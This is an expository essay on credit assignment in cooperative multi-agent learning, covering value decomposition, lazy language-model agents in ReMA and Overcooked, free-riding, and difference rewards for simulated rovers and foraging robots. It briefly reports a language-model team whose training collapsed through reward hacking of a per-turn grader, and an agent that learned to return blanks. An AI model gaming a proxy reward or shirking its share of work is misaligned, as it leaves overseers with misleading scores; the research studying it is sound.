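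Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* and illustrated it with two footballers who learn from their team's goals. Suppose one scores with 40 per cent of its shots and the other, which has practised less, with 10 per cent. If each attack allows one shot, the weaker player earns the team an average of 0.1 goals by shooting and 0.4 by leaving the shot to its partner. It learns not to shoot, so it never improves, even if the team would have won more matches with two good scorers. If only the scorer were rewarded for a goal, the weaker player would average 0.1 for shooting and nothing for not shooting, so it would keep practising.

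The researchers trained pairs of agents in small grid mazes where each agent saw only the few squares around it. In a task called Fetch, the team got 3 points whenever either agent picked up an object on the far side and 5 when it brought the object back. The researchers first had a single network choose both agents' actions. This network could end up using only one agent, because the other's clumsy first attempts got in the way and lowered the team's reward. When the researchers instead trained the agents separately on the team's reward, an agent often received points for something its partner had done out of sight, and it could not tell that its own actions had not earned them.

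The remedy, value decomposition, still uses only the team's reward. Each agent has a network that estimates a value $Q_i$ from the agent's own observations so far, $h_i$, and the action it might take, $a_i$. The program adds the estimates,

$$Q_{\text{team}}\approx Q_1(h_1,a_1)+Q_2(h_2,a_2),$$

and trains both networks so that the sum predicts the team's future reward. When agent 2 is about to deliver an object, usually only its own observations show this, so the sum becomes accurate only if agent 2's estimate rises. In a trained pair, each agent's estimate did generally rise before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the program never told the networks who had earned what. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate.

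Across seven tasks, pairs trained with value decomposition did much better on average than pairs trained in either of the simpler ways. But laziness persisted in Fetch when the maze had a single corridor, unless the two agents also shared network weights. Sharing weights probably helps because each agent can then do whatever the other learns, so neither stays the weaker player. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes QMIX, a later method that replaces the plain sum with a more flexible combination.

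### A partner that returned blanks

The problem has since reappeared in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns solving a mathematics problem. The meta-thinking agent plans the solution and checks progress, while the reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both run on the same language model with different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn by either agent gets equal credit for it.

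One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE, which is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The meta-thinking agent noticed the two Ls but missed the second E, and worked out 7!/2! = 2,520 by itself. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The meta-thinking agent then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent copied out the wrong answer. A partner that counted the letters could have corrected the mistake.

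To measure contributions, Zhang and colleagues hid one message at a time from the model and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If *p* stands for the probabilities with the message visible and *q* for those with it hidden, the difference is

$$D=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

A message that changes nothing scores 0. If there are only two possible next words and the message shifts their probabilities from 50:50 to 90:10, it scores about 0.37. The score measures influence, which isn't necessarily useful work, because a confident mistake can also change what comes next.

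Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell steadily towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Telling the reasoning agent never to return an empty response narrowed the gap, but its influence stayed lower than before training.

| Average score on seven mathematics tests (%) | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
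|---|---|---|---|
| Team before training | 30.6 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Team trained with the shared reward | 42.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single trained agent | 45.7 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Team trained with the remedy | 48.1 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Training with the shared reward improved the team's average, but an agent trained alone did better at all three model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter team became unstable, and its reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps.

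### Why blanks paid off

If a blank makes no difference to the answer, the credit it gains and loses tends to cancel out, as it did for modules that did not affect their robot's progress. Equal credit for every turn therefore does not explain the blanks by itself, and something else must have favoured doing less.

Zhang and colleagues trace it to a correction in the training formula. The program makes several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If *A* is the resulting advantage and *T* is the number of turns, each turn is reinforced in proportion to

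$$\frac{A}{T}.$$

The division was meant to stop long attempts from dominating the training. But suppose two attempts begin alike and both succeed with *A* = 1, one after two turns and the other after six. Each turn of the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one gets 1/6, so the choice that led to the short attempt receives three times the reinforcement. Attempts with blanks or copied messages did have fewer turns during the first 20 training steps.

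The explanation is incomplete, though, because the formula favours short attempts only when they tend to do better than average. Zhang and colleagues write that it also penalises a short failure less than a long one, but their equation does the opposite. When *A* = −1, each turn of the short attempt gets −1/2 and each turn of the long one gets −1/6. Short attempts may well have done better than average on problems that the meta-thinking agent could solve alone, but the researchers compared only the number of turns, not how often the lazy attempts succeeded.

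### What the remedy changed

The researchers removed the division by *T* and added two kinds of credit for individual steps:

$$A_{\text{step}}=\tilde A+0.1\,\tilde C+0.1\,\tilde R.$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the usual advantage from the final answer. $\tilde C$ measures how much a step influences the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts so that it depends less on the exact wording. $\tilde R$ scores a new option that lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns credit if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

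With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training, and the team overtook the single agent. On a test of olympiad problems, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 52.3 per cent, compared with 42.6 for the lazy team. The score fell to 47.9 when the division by *T* was restored, to 45.3 without the influence credit, and to 50.6 without restarts. The turn count was therefore only part of the problem, but these comparisons did not measure influence, so they do not show how much each change reduced laziness. The full version also practised restarts on prepared examples before reinforcement learning, which may account for some of its lead.

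Influence is a proxy reward, and other proxies can make training worse. When Zhang and colleagues instead had a separate model grade every turn, training collapsed after only 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

### A cook that mostly waited

A team with members that do nothing can also earn a high reward. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained two small language-model agents to play the cooking game Overcooked. The agents had to cook three onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, and each delivery rewarded both agents. Each agent had a separate half of the kitchen with everything it needed.

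After training, the pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups per episode. One cook spent about 69 per cent of its choices loading onions and also handled the later stages, while the other chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. They never passed each other anything. When each cook worked alone, one delivered four soups and the other two, so the idle cook had also learned to make and deliver soup.

Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler. The imbalance seems milder than that, since the pair delivered more soups than the better cook did alone. The second cook presumably contributed something when it was not waiting. The share of its choices that were waits may also overstate how much time it spent idle, because carrying an onion takes several steps and a wait may take only one. The researchers checked the exact roles in only one training run.

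Waiting was not a workable strategy in another layout, which forced the cooks to cooperate. One side of the kitchen had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window, so neither cook could deliver soup alone. Trained pairs delivered an average of 7.6 soups there. The training method and the shared reward were the same, but an idle partner would have reduced the reward to zero.

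You can't tell whether an agent is idle from its own score. Mao and Perrault trained seven agents in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, and rewarded them for the total number of apples eaten. Three agents mainly ate, three mainly cleaned and one hardly moved. The cleaners ate nothing, but the others depended on their work. When all seven shared one set of trainable parameters, they failed to divide the work and collected almost no apples. Sharing parameters had helped against laziness in Fetch, but it can evidently also prevent useful specialisation.

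### Idleness without an advantage

Researchers often call lazy agents free-riders. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding as a problem that one shared-reward method does not directly address. The term fits in that an idle agent receives a full share of what its partner produces. But unlike the foraging robots that ignored the heavy tokens, a lazy agent gains no advantage over its partner, because both get the same reward and neither reproduces. In ReMA, both agents even use the same network.

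The lazy agent, in this case the reasoning agent, would also have given up nothing by working well. If it had counted the letters of ELLIPSE correctly, both agents would have been rewarded. It stayed idle because training did not lead it to that better behaviour. Team selection in mixed teams also rewards idle members, but their genomes compete with their team-mates' genomes for places in the next generation.

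Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, produced real free-riding among language-model agents by replacing a shared reward with individual ones. Each of four agents held a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four in ascending order. The researchers rewarded each agent only for submitting a correct list itself, so sending its number helped only the others. More and more agents waited to read their team-mates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. The teams succeeded in 13 per cent of trials.

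In evolved teams of clones, sharing the same genes prevents free-riding, but it persisted here even though all four agents were copies of one model. This training method credits an agent's actions only with that agent's own reward, so the benefit to its team-mates does not reinforce sending a number.

### When a shared reward is enough

The same agents succeeded in 93 per cent of trials when they shared the reward

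$$R=S\left(1-0.25\,\frac{\text{tokens used by the team}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right),$$

where *S* is 1 if any agent submits the correct list and 0 otherwise. A token is a word or part of a word, so the deduction discourages needless messages. Because it comes out of the team's reward, an agent can't gain at its team-mates' expense by leaving the writing to them.

Early in training, about half of these teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80 per cent of teams had settled on each agent sending one message to everybody. A shared reward can therefore eliminate idleness when every member holds something the others need. In a second task, the agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could reach alone, and shared and individual rewards worked about equally well. Jha and colleagues used small models and trained each version only once.

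Shared rewards have also worked in larger teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The same model filled every role, and everything it wrote received equal credit for the organisation's total reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

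The researchers penalised the chief executive for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, which ruled out the simplest way of leaving the work to one agent. Offers of help are also not evidence that everyone contributed. A single agent that had to write as much as the whole eight-specialist organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage, but took about three times as long.

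Each member's contribution is harder to detect in a larger team, as Christensen and colleagues found with their many-legged robots. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains that under a shared reward, each agent's reward also depends on the luck of all the others, so the noise grows with the size of the team. A less noisy signal based on individual contributions did not improve training with three agents, but with nine, agents trained on such a signal did better than those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

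## Rovers rewarded for what each adds to the team

One remedy for the noise in a shared reward is to reward each agent with the difference between the team's score and the score the team would have had without that agent. *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) tested this difference reward on simulated planetary rovers, alongside a shared reward and a selfish one.

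### The rover task

The rovers move on a flat, bounded plain with scattered points of interest. Each point has a value, and an observation is worth more the closer the rover is. Any number of rovers can observe the same point, but only the nearest one adds to the team's score, because the others contribute no new information. If $V_j$ is the value of point *j*, $L_j$ its location and $L_{i,t}$ the location of rover *i* at time *t*, the team's score is

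$$G=\sum_t\sum_j\frac{V_j}{\min_i\delta(L_j,L_{i,t})},\qquad \delta(x,y)=\max\{\lVert x-y\rVert^2,\,d^2\}.$$

The measure δ is the squared distance, with a lower limit so that the score does not shoot up when a rover stands right on a point. In the 2004 experiments, *d* was 5. (The paper prints "min" where this formula has "max", but its explanation calls for a lower limit.)

A rover divides its surroundings into four quarters and gets two readings for each. One rises with the value and closeness of the points there, and the other with the number and closeness of other rovers. A small neural network turns the eight readings into a movement.

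Each rover evolves its own population of ten such networks. Before each trial of 15 time steps, it picks its best network 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, then slightly changes all the connection strengths to make a new one. After the trial, the fitness function scores the new network, which joins the population, and the worst network is dropped. Networks compete only with others in the same rover, so a rover, unlike the foraging robots, gains nothing by outscoring its team-mates.

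### Three ways to score a rover

The first option is to give every rover the team's score, *G*. The second scores a rover as if it were alone on the plain:

$$P_i=\sum_t\sum_j\frac{V_j}{\delta(L_j,L_{i,t})}.$$

The third is the difference reward,

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i}),$$

where *z* describes the whole situation and $z_{-i}$ the same situation without rover *i*. A point adds to a rover's *D* only if the rover is the nearest one to it, and then only by the amount that its observation improves on the second-nearest rover's.

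Suppose two rovers, A and B, are on a plain with two points 100 units apart, one worth 250 and the other 150. Observing a point from within 5 units brings its value divided by 25 at each time step, which is 10 for the richer point and 6 for the poorer one. Observing either point from near the other brings less than 0.03, which is small enough to ignore here.

| Positions | *G* | *P* of A | *P* of B | *D* of A | *D* of B |
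|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the richer point | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A at the richer point, B at the poorer | 16 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

When both rovers are at the richer point, the team would still score 10 without A, so A's *D* is 0, and so is B's. When they split up, the team scores 16. It would score 6 without A and 10 without B, so A's *D* is 10 and B's is 6.

If B leaves the richer point for the poorer one, the team gains 6 points. B's *P* drops from 10 to 6, so evolution under *P* favours networks that keep B at the richer point. B's *D* rises from 0 to 6, matching the team's gain.

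Under *P*, a rover that stays at the richer point duplicates one job and leaves another undone. This is not free-riding, since *P* gives it nothing for its team-mates' observations. Under *D*, both rovers get nothing at the richer point although the team scores 10 there, so *D* does not divide the team's points among them. Rewarding only the carriers of a heavy token also singled out the robots that did the work, but *D* gives no reward for work that a team-mate would have done anyway.

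The 2004 paper also gives a shortened formula for *D*, which credits a rover with the full value of every point to which it is nearest. Because this formula does not subtract the value of the second-nearest rover's observation, it would reward a rover for moving slightly closer to a point than a team-mate that is already observing it. The formula in the researchers' later work includes the subtraction.

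### Alignment and sensitivity

Agogino and Tumer look for two properties in a fitness function. The first is alignment with the team's score, which they call factoredness. A function $g_i$ is aligned if, for any two situations *z* and *z′* that differ only in what rover *i* does,

$$g_i(z)\ge g_i(z')\iff G(z)\ge G(z').$$

*P* fails this test when B moves to the poorer point, because *P* falls while *G* rises. *G* passes trivially. *D* passes because its second term, the team's score without the rover, doesn't depend on what the rover does. Any change in the rover's behaviour therefore changes *D* and *G* by the same amount.

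The second property is sensitivity to the rover's own actions rather than to those of its team-mates. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, examined both properties in more detail. A draft of that paper defines sensitivity as the average of the ratio

$$\frac{\text{change in }g_i\text{ when only rover }i\text{ changes}}{\text{change in }g_i\text{ when only the others change}}.$$

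Suppose 28 more rovers are exploring distant parts of the plain. In one trial they score 130 points per step while A and B are both at the richer point, for a team total of 140. In the next, B rightly moves to the poorer point, but the 28 others happen to score only 110, so the total falls to 126. B's new network scores 14 points lower than its old one on *G* but 6 points higher on *D*, because the 28 others' points appear in both terms of *D* and cancel out.

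*P* is perfectly sensitive because nothing the other rovers do can change it. *D* is slightly less sensitive, since A's *D* rises from 0 to 10 if B leaves the richer point, even though A has not moved.

### Crowded plains, noisy sensors and short range

In the first of the 2004 experiments, ten rovers started near the middle of the plain and faced the same points in every trial. The researchers had placed the points so that rovers might crowd around a very valuable one. Rovers evolved with *D* did best by a wide margin. Those evolved with *P* did better at first than those evolved with *G*, because they quickly learned to drive towards a point. The *P* rovers then stopped improving, and the *G* rovers slowly overtook them.

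In the second experiment, a point lost value every time the nearest rover observed it, which hurt the rovers evolved with *G* the most. In the third, 30 rovers faced 30 points that changed position and value in every trial. *D* again produced the best teams. *P* worked especially badly, and Agogino and Tumer attribute this to rovers heading for high-value points that others were already observing.

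The later experiments covered teams of 5 to 70 rovers, with as many points as rovers. With five rovers on a continually changing plain, *P* did as well as *G*, since the rovers hardly met. In larger teams, the score relative to the number of points fell faster under *P* and *G* than under *D*, so *D*'s lead grew. But the plain stayed the same size, so larger teams were also more crowded, and the experiments can't separate the effect of having more team-mates from that of having them closer.

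The draft's results for noise are less favourable to *D* than the published abstract suggests, which says that *D*'s advantage increases as the task becomes larger and noisier and communication becomes more limited. Random errors of 5 per cent in the sensors and movements did little harm under any of the three functions. When the researchers raised the sensor error to 80 per cent of the reading, the performance of rovers evolved with *D* fell the most, although they still did far better than the others. Rovers evolved with *P* improved slightly, apparently because noise stopped them from learning some of the behaviour that hurt the team.

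Limited communication had a clearer effect. Agogino and Tumer restricted 30 rovers to calculating their scores from team-mates within 4 units, a range covering about 1 per cent of the plain. This barely affected rovers evolved with *D*, but those evolved with *G* did much worse.

The two-rover example shows why. At the richer point, B can see A, so B's local version of *G* is 10. If B drives to the poorer point, it can no longer see A or count A's 10 points, so its local *G* falls to 6. Local *G* is then as misleading as *P*. B's local *D* still rises from 0 to 6, because at the richer point B only needs to know that A is beside it. In the experiments, rovers using *G* did better than those using *P* only when they could see more than 20 units. *D* kept working well until the range fell to 2 units, apart from a dip at around 10.

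### What the large percentages measure

Agogino and Tumer reported in 2004 that *D* outperformed *G* by up to 600 per cent, and in 2008 by up to 400 per cent. Both gains are over rovers evolved with the team's score, but the draft describes the 2008 figure as a gain "over random rovers", which seems to mean that the researchers first subtracted what rovers with random controllers achieve. The figure can't be a ratio of total scores, because that would require a fivefold difference and the widest of the draft's graphs runs only from 400 to 1,200 points.

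Suppose random rovers score 1,100 points, rovers evolved with *G* score 1,140 and rovers evolved with *D* score 1,300. The *D* score is only 14 per cent higher than the *G* score, but its improvement over the random score is 400 per cent larger (200 points against 40). The 2004 figure may also compare improvements over a random score. The graph for that year's 30-rover experiment runs from 1,100 to 1,450, so it can't show one total seven times as high as another.

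### Choosing better partners for the test

An evaluation that uses a difference reward still depends partly on luck. A network that drives its rover to a valuable point gets a *D* of 0 if a team-mate is already there, even if the network would be useful in a better team. Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, looked for ways to make a network's evaluation depend less on its team-mates, in teams of 10 to 100.

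They used cooperative coevolution, in which the program repeatedly builds a team by drawing one network from each agent's population. In the standard version, every network in the team gets the team's score. Networks then tend to evolve to work tolerably with almost any team-mates instead of very well with the best ones.

Colby and Tumer replaced the team's score with *D* and tried two additions. The first was leniency. A network worked in ten different teams and kept only its best result, and the number of teams fell over the generations. The second was a hall of fame, a record of the best teams so far. Half of a network's fitness was its ordinary *D*, and the other half measured what happened when it took the place of its counterpart in the best recorded team:

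$$F_i=\tfrac12D_i+\tfrac12\,(G_{\text{record with }i}-G_{\text{record}}).$$

They tested these versions on the rover task and on a scatter task, in which agents had to spread out as far as possible. *D* alone improved the team's performance by up to 50 per cent over networks scored with *G*, and *D* with the hall of fame by up to 75 per cent. The hall of fame gave the best results in both tasks, and its lead grew with team size. Leniency made little difference to teams of ten but helped larger ones.

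The scatter task also shows that a designer may have to choose the comparison carefully. The team's score was the average distance from each agent to its nearest team-mate. Removing an agent leaves the others with more room, so the team nearly always scores higher without it. Colby and Tumer therefore replaced the missing agent with a default one at a fixed distance of 1. Unlike their rover formula, their printed formula for this task gives only the score with the default agent and doesn't subtract it from the team's actual score, so it is unclear exactly what the scattering agents were rewarded for.

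### The team without the rover

Calculating *D* requires knowing what the team would have scored without the rover. In a simulation, the program removes the rover from the formula for *G* and recalculates. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) explain in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* that this is hard outside a simulation because an agent rarely knows where all the others are and what they are doing, and often doesn't know the formula for the team's score either.

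Deleting the rover also leaves its team-mates' paths unchanged, although the rovers sense one another and might have moved differently without it. Suppose B would have stayed at the richer point, but A's arrival prompts it to leave for the poorer one. A has raised the team's score from 10 to 16, a contribution of 6 points. But the program calculates the score without A by leaving B at the poorer point, which gives 6 instead of 10, so it credits A with 10 points. The proof that *D* is aligned therefore holds strictly only if a rover's behaviour does not change what its team-mates do during the trial.

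### When one rover is not enough

*D* also offers little guidance when several agents must act at once. Proper and Tumer (2013), in *Graphical Models in Continuous Domains for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the rover task so that a point counted only if three rovers observed it together. Suppose that observation is worth 9. The first two rovers to arrive add nothing, so each has a *D* of 0. When the third arrives, all three have a *D* of 9, because the observation fails if any one of them leaves. Unless two others are already there, a rover gets no sign that the point is worth approaching.

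*G* has the same problem, since the team also scores 0 until the third rover arrives. *D* measures a rover's effect on *G*, so it can't reflect progress that doesn't raise *G*. A rover waiting alone is like the first stag hunter among hare hunters, except that the rover may have given up nothing to be there.

Proper and Tumer used ten learning rovers and 30 points. When the rovers started scattered across the plain, *D* did not help, and they failed to learn to meet. They succeeded only with coordination graphs, a method in which neighbouring agents choose their actions jointly. When the rovers started crowded together in the middle, *D* was very useful, because the main difficulty was staying out of one another's way. Proper and Tumer concluded that difference rewards suit congested tasks and coordination graphs suit tasks that need specific joint actions.

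Colby and Tumer (2015) seem to reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*. They analysed a two-agent game with a common payoff, in which the best result requires both agents to choose the right action at the same time. They proved that if the right action currently has a below-average payoff, an agent is more likely to choose it in the next generation under *D* than under *G*.

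Their own formulas show how limited this help is. In the model, an action spreads in proportion to its payoff, as under roulette-wheel selection. Switching from *G* to *D* adds the same positive constant *A* to the payoff of every action. If $x$ is the current share of the right action, $u$ its payoff and $\bar u$ the average payoff, its next share is

$$x'_G=x\,\frac{u}{\bar u},\qquad x'_D=x\,\frac{u+A}{\bar u+A}.$$

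Adding a constant makes the slices of the wheel more equal, which slows every change. Suppose the agents get 10 points if both choose the right action, 6 if both choose a safer one and none if their actions differ. If 20 per cent of each population chooses the right action, its share falls to 9 per cent under *G* but only to 16 per cent under *D*. If half of each population chooses it, its share rises to 62.5 per cent under *G* but only to 55 per cent under *D*.

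The threshold is 37.5 per cent under both rewards, so *D* delays the loss of cooperation but doesn't make cooperation easier to establish. A longer delay could still allow more time for the share to rise above the threshold by chance. The result has little bearing on the original rover experiments, because the program selected networks by rank and adding a constant to every score would have changed nothing.

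### Estimating the difference locally

Colby and colleagues proposed a way around the missing information in 2016. A central station broadcasts the team's score, and each agent learns to predict it from its own situation and action alone. The agent then estimates its difference reward as

$$\hat D_i=G-\hat G_i(\text{default situation, default action}),$$

where $\hat G_i$ is its prediction. It needs neither its team-mates' positions nor the formula for *G*.

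It is not obvious why this should reduce noise, because the prediction contains no information about what the other rovers did at that moment. It probably helps because of how the researchers combined it with evolution. Each network had its own predictor, which learned from the scores of the teams the network worked in. If a network was placed in a good team, its predictor would learn to predict high scores, and the network would get less credit for them.

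| Rover task | 10 rovers | 100 rovers |
|---|---|---|
| Final score compared with exact *D* | 88% | 79% |
| Gain over rovers scored with *G* | 23% | 49% |
| Random situations in which the prediction agreed with *G* about the effect of an action | 94% | 78% |

These percentages imply that exact *D* beat *G* by about 40 per cent with ten rovers and by nearly 90 per cent with 100. The estimate kept more than half of that advantage in both cases. In a simpler task, 1,000 agents each chose one of ten nights to visit a bar that was most enjoyable with ten guests. There the estimate eventually worked as well as exact *D* and almost ten times better than *G*, but the agents took longer to learn.

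The researchers also transferred networks from simulation to five wheeled robots, with ten people standing in for the points of interest. A central computer gave each robot the positions of the others. The robots observed nine people in the first arrangement and all ten after the people moved. The trial is evidence that the learned behaviour works outside the simulator, but it doesn't test the advantage of the estimate, because the researchers ran no robots evolved with *G* or *P* for comparison.

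### A difference reward measured in seconds

Foraging robots that work without a central station may not even know the team's score. A robot can, however, time itself. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, studied robots that learn how to react when they are about to collide. After each such encounter, a robot spends some time *a* avoiding the others and then some time *w* working undisturbed until the next one. An earlier reward, the Effectiveness Index, was the share of time lost:

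$$EI_i=\frac{a_i}{a_i+w_i}.$$

An action that lowers a robot's own index may raise the other robots' indices. Kaminka and Douchan describe robots trying to enter the collection area while others try to leave. Those outside should back off, but backing off takes time, so a robot gets a better index by pushing forward.

Their Aligned Effectiveness Index is the difference reward for the sum of all the robots' indices:

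$$AEI_i=\sum_j EI_j(\text{with }i)-\sum_j EI_j(\text{without }i).$$

The robots again try to keep it low. Kaminka and Douchan proved that in a simplified model, robots that do this reach a combination of actions where no single robot could help the swarm by changing its own action. The model assumes that every collision involves all the robots and that the same joint response always has the same result.

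Real robots can't measure how much time they cost the others, so they have to guess. If a robot has *n* others nearby and assumes that it costs each of them $A_0$ seconds, its estimate is

$$\widehat{AEI}_i=\frac{a_i+nA_0}{a_i+w_i}.$$

Suppose a robot at the entrance loses 2 seconds out of 20 by pushing forward and 5 out of 20 by backing off. Its own index is 0.10 for pushing and 0.25 for backing off. If three neighbours each lose 4 seconds when it pushes and nothing when it backs off, the correct values are 0.70 and 0.25, and the robot should back off. One guess Kaminka and Douchan tried for each neighbour's loss was the robot's own lowest average avoidance time, here 2 seconds. This adds 0.30 to both options, so the robot still pushes. A fixed guess can change the decision only if the two responses lead to different intervals before the next collision.

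The test results were likewise mixed. In a warehouse simulator, the robots chose between a short and a long evasive move. With an ordinary learning algorithm, the selfish index did better than every estimate of the aligned one. With an algorithm that gave longer intervals more weight, the estimate using the lowest avoidance time did best.

Kaminka and Douchan also tested small physical robots on a tabletop in hour-long runs. A fixed rule that made every robot use the short move worked best with four robots, but with eight, the best swarms contained robots that reacted to collisions in different ways. The robot tests therefore support diversity in larger swarms more strongly than they support the aligned index itself.

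### A learner that tolerated a selfish reward

Alignment alone does not explain why one learning method in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* did as well under a selfish reward as under a difference reward, while another did much worse. The researchers simulated 4 to 36 foraging robots in three arenas and trained them for 12 simulated hours. The selfish reward was a robot's undisturbed working time minus its collision time,

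$$\Omega_i=w_i-a_i.$$

The difference reward also deducted an estimate of the time the other robots lost.

Each robot had eight sensors that detected whether another robot was close. R-learning, the method that did much worse, treated each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of readings as a separate situation. The modular method gave each sensor its own small learner, which had only two situations to distinguish. Each learner voted for a direction, and the robot picked a direction at random, favouring those with more votes.

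The researchers had no explanation for the difference, but the voting rule may account for it. A learner whose sensor detects no robot always votes for its own direction, whatever reward it has received. If only one sensor detects a robot, seven of the eight votes are fixed in advance and point towards free space, so a selfish reward can distort only the remaining vote. By contrast, R-learning has to learn the whole response from the reward. This explanation is weaker for crowded swarms, where more sensors detect neighbours and more votes depend on learning. Replacing the learned votes with random ones would show how much the reward affected the modular robots.
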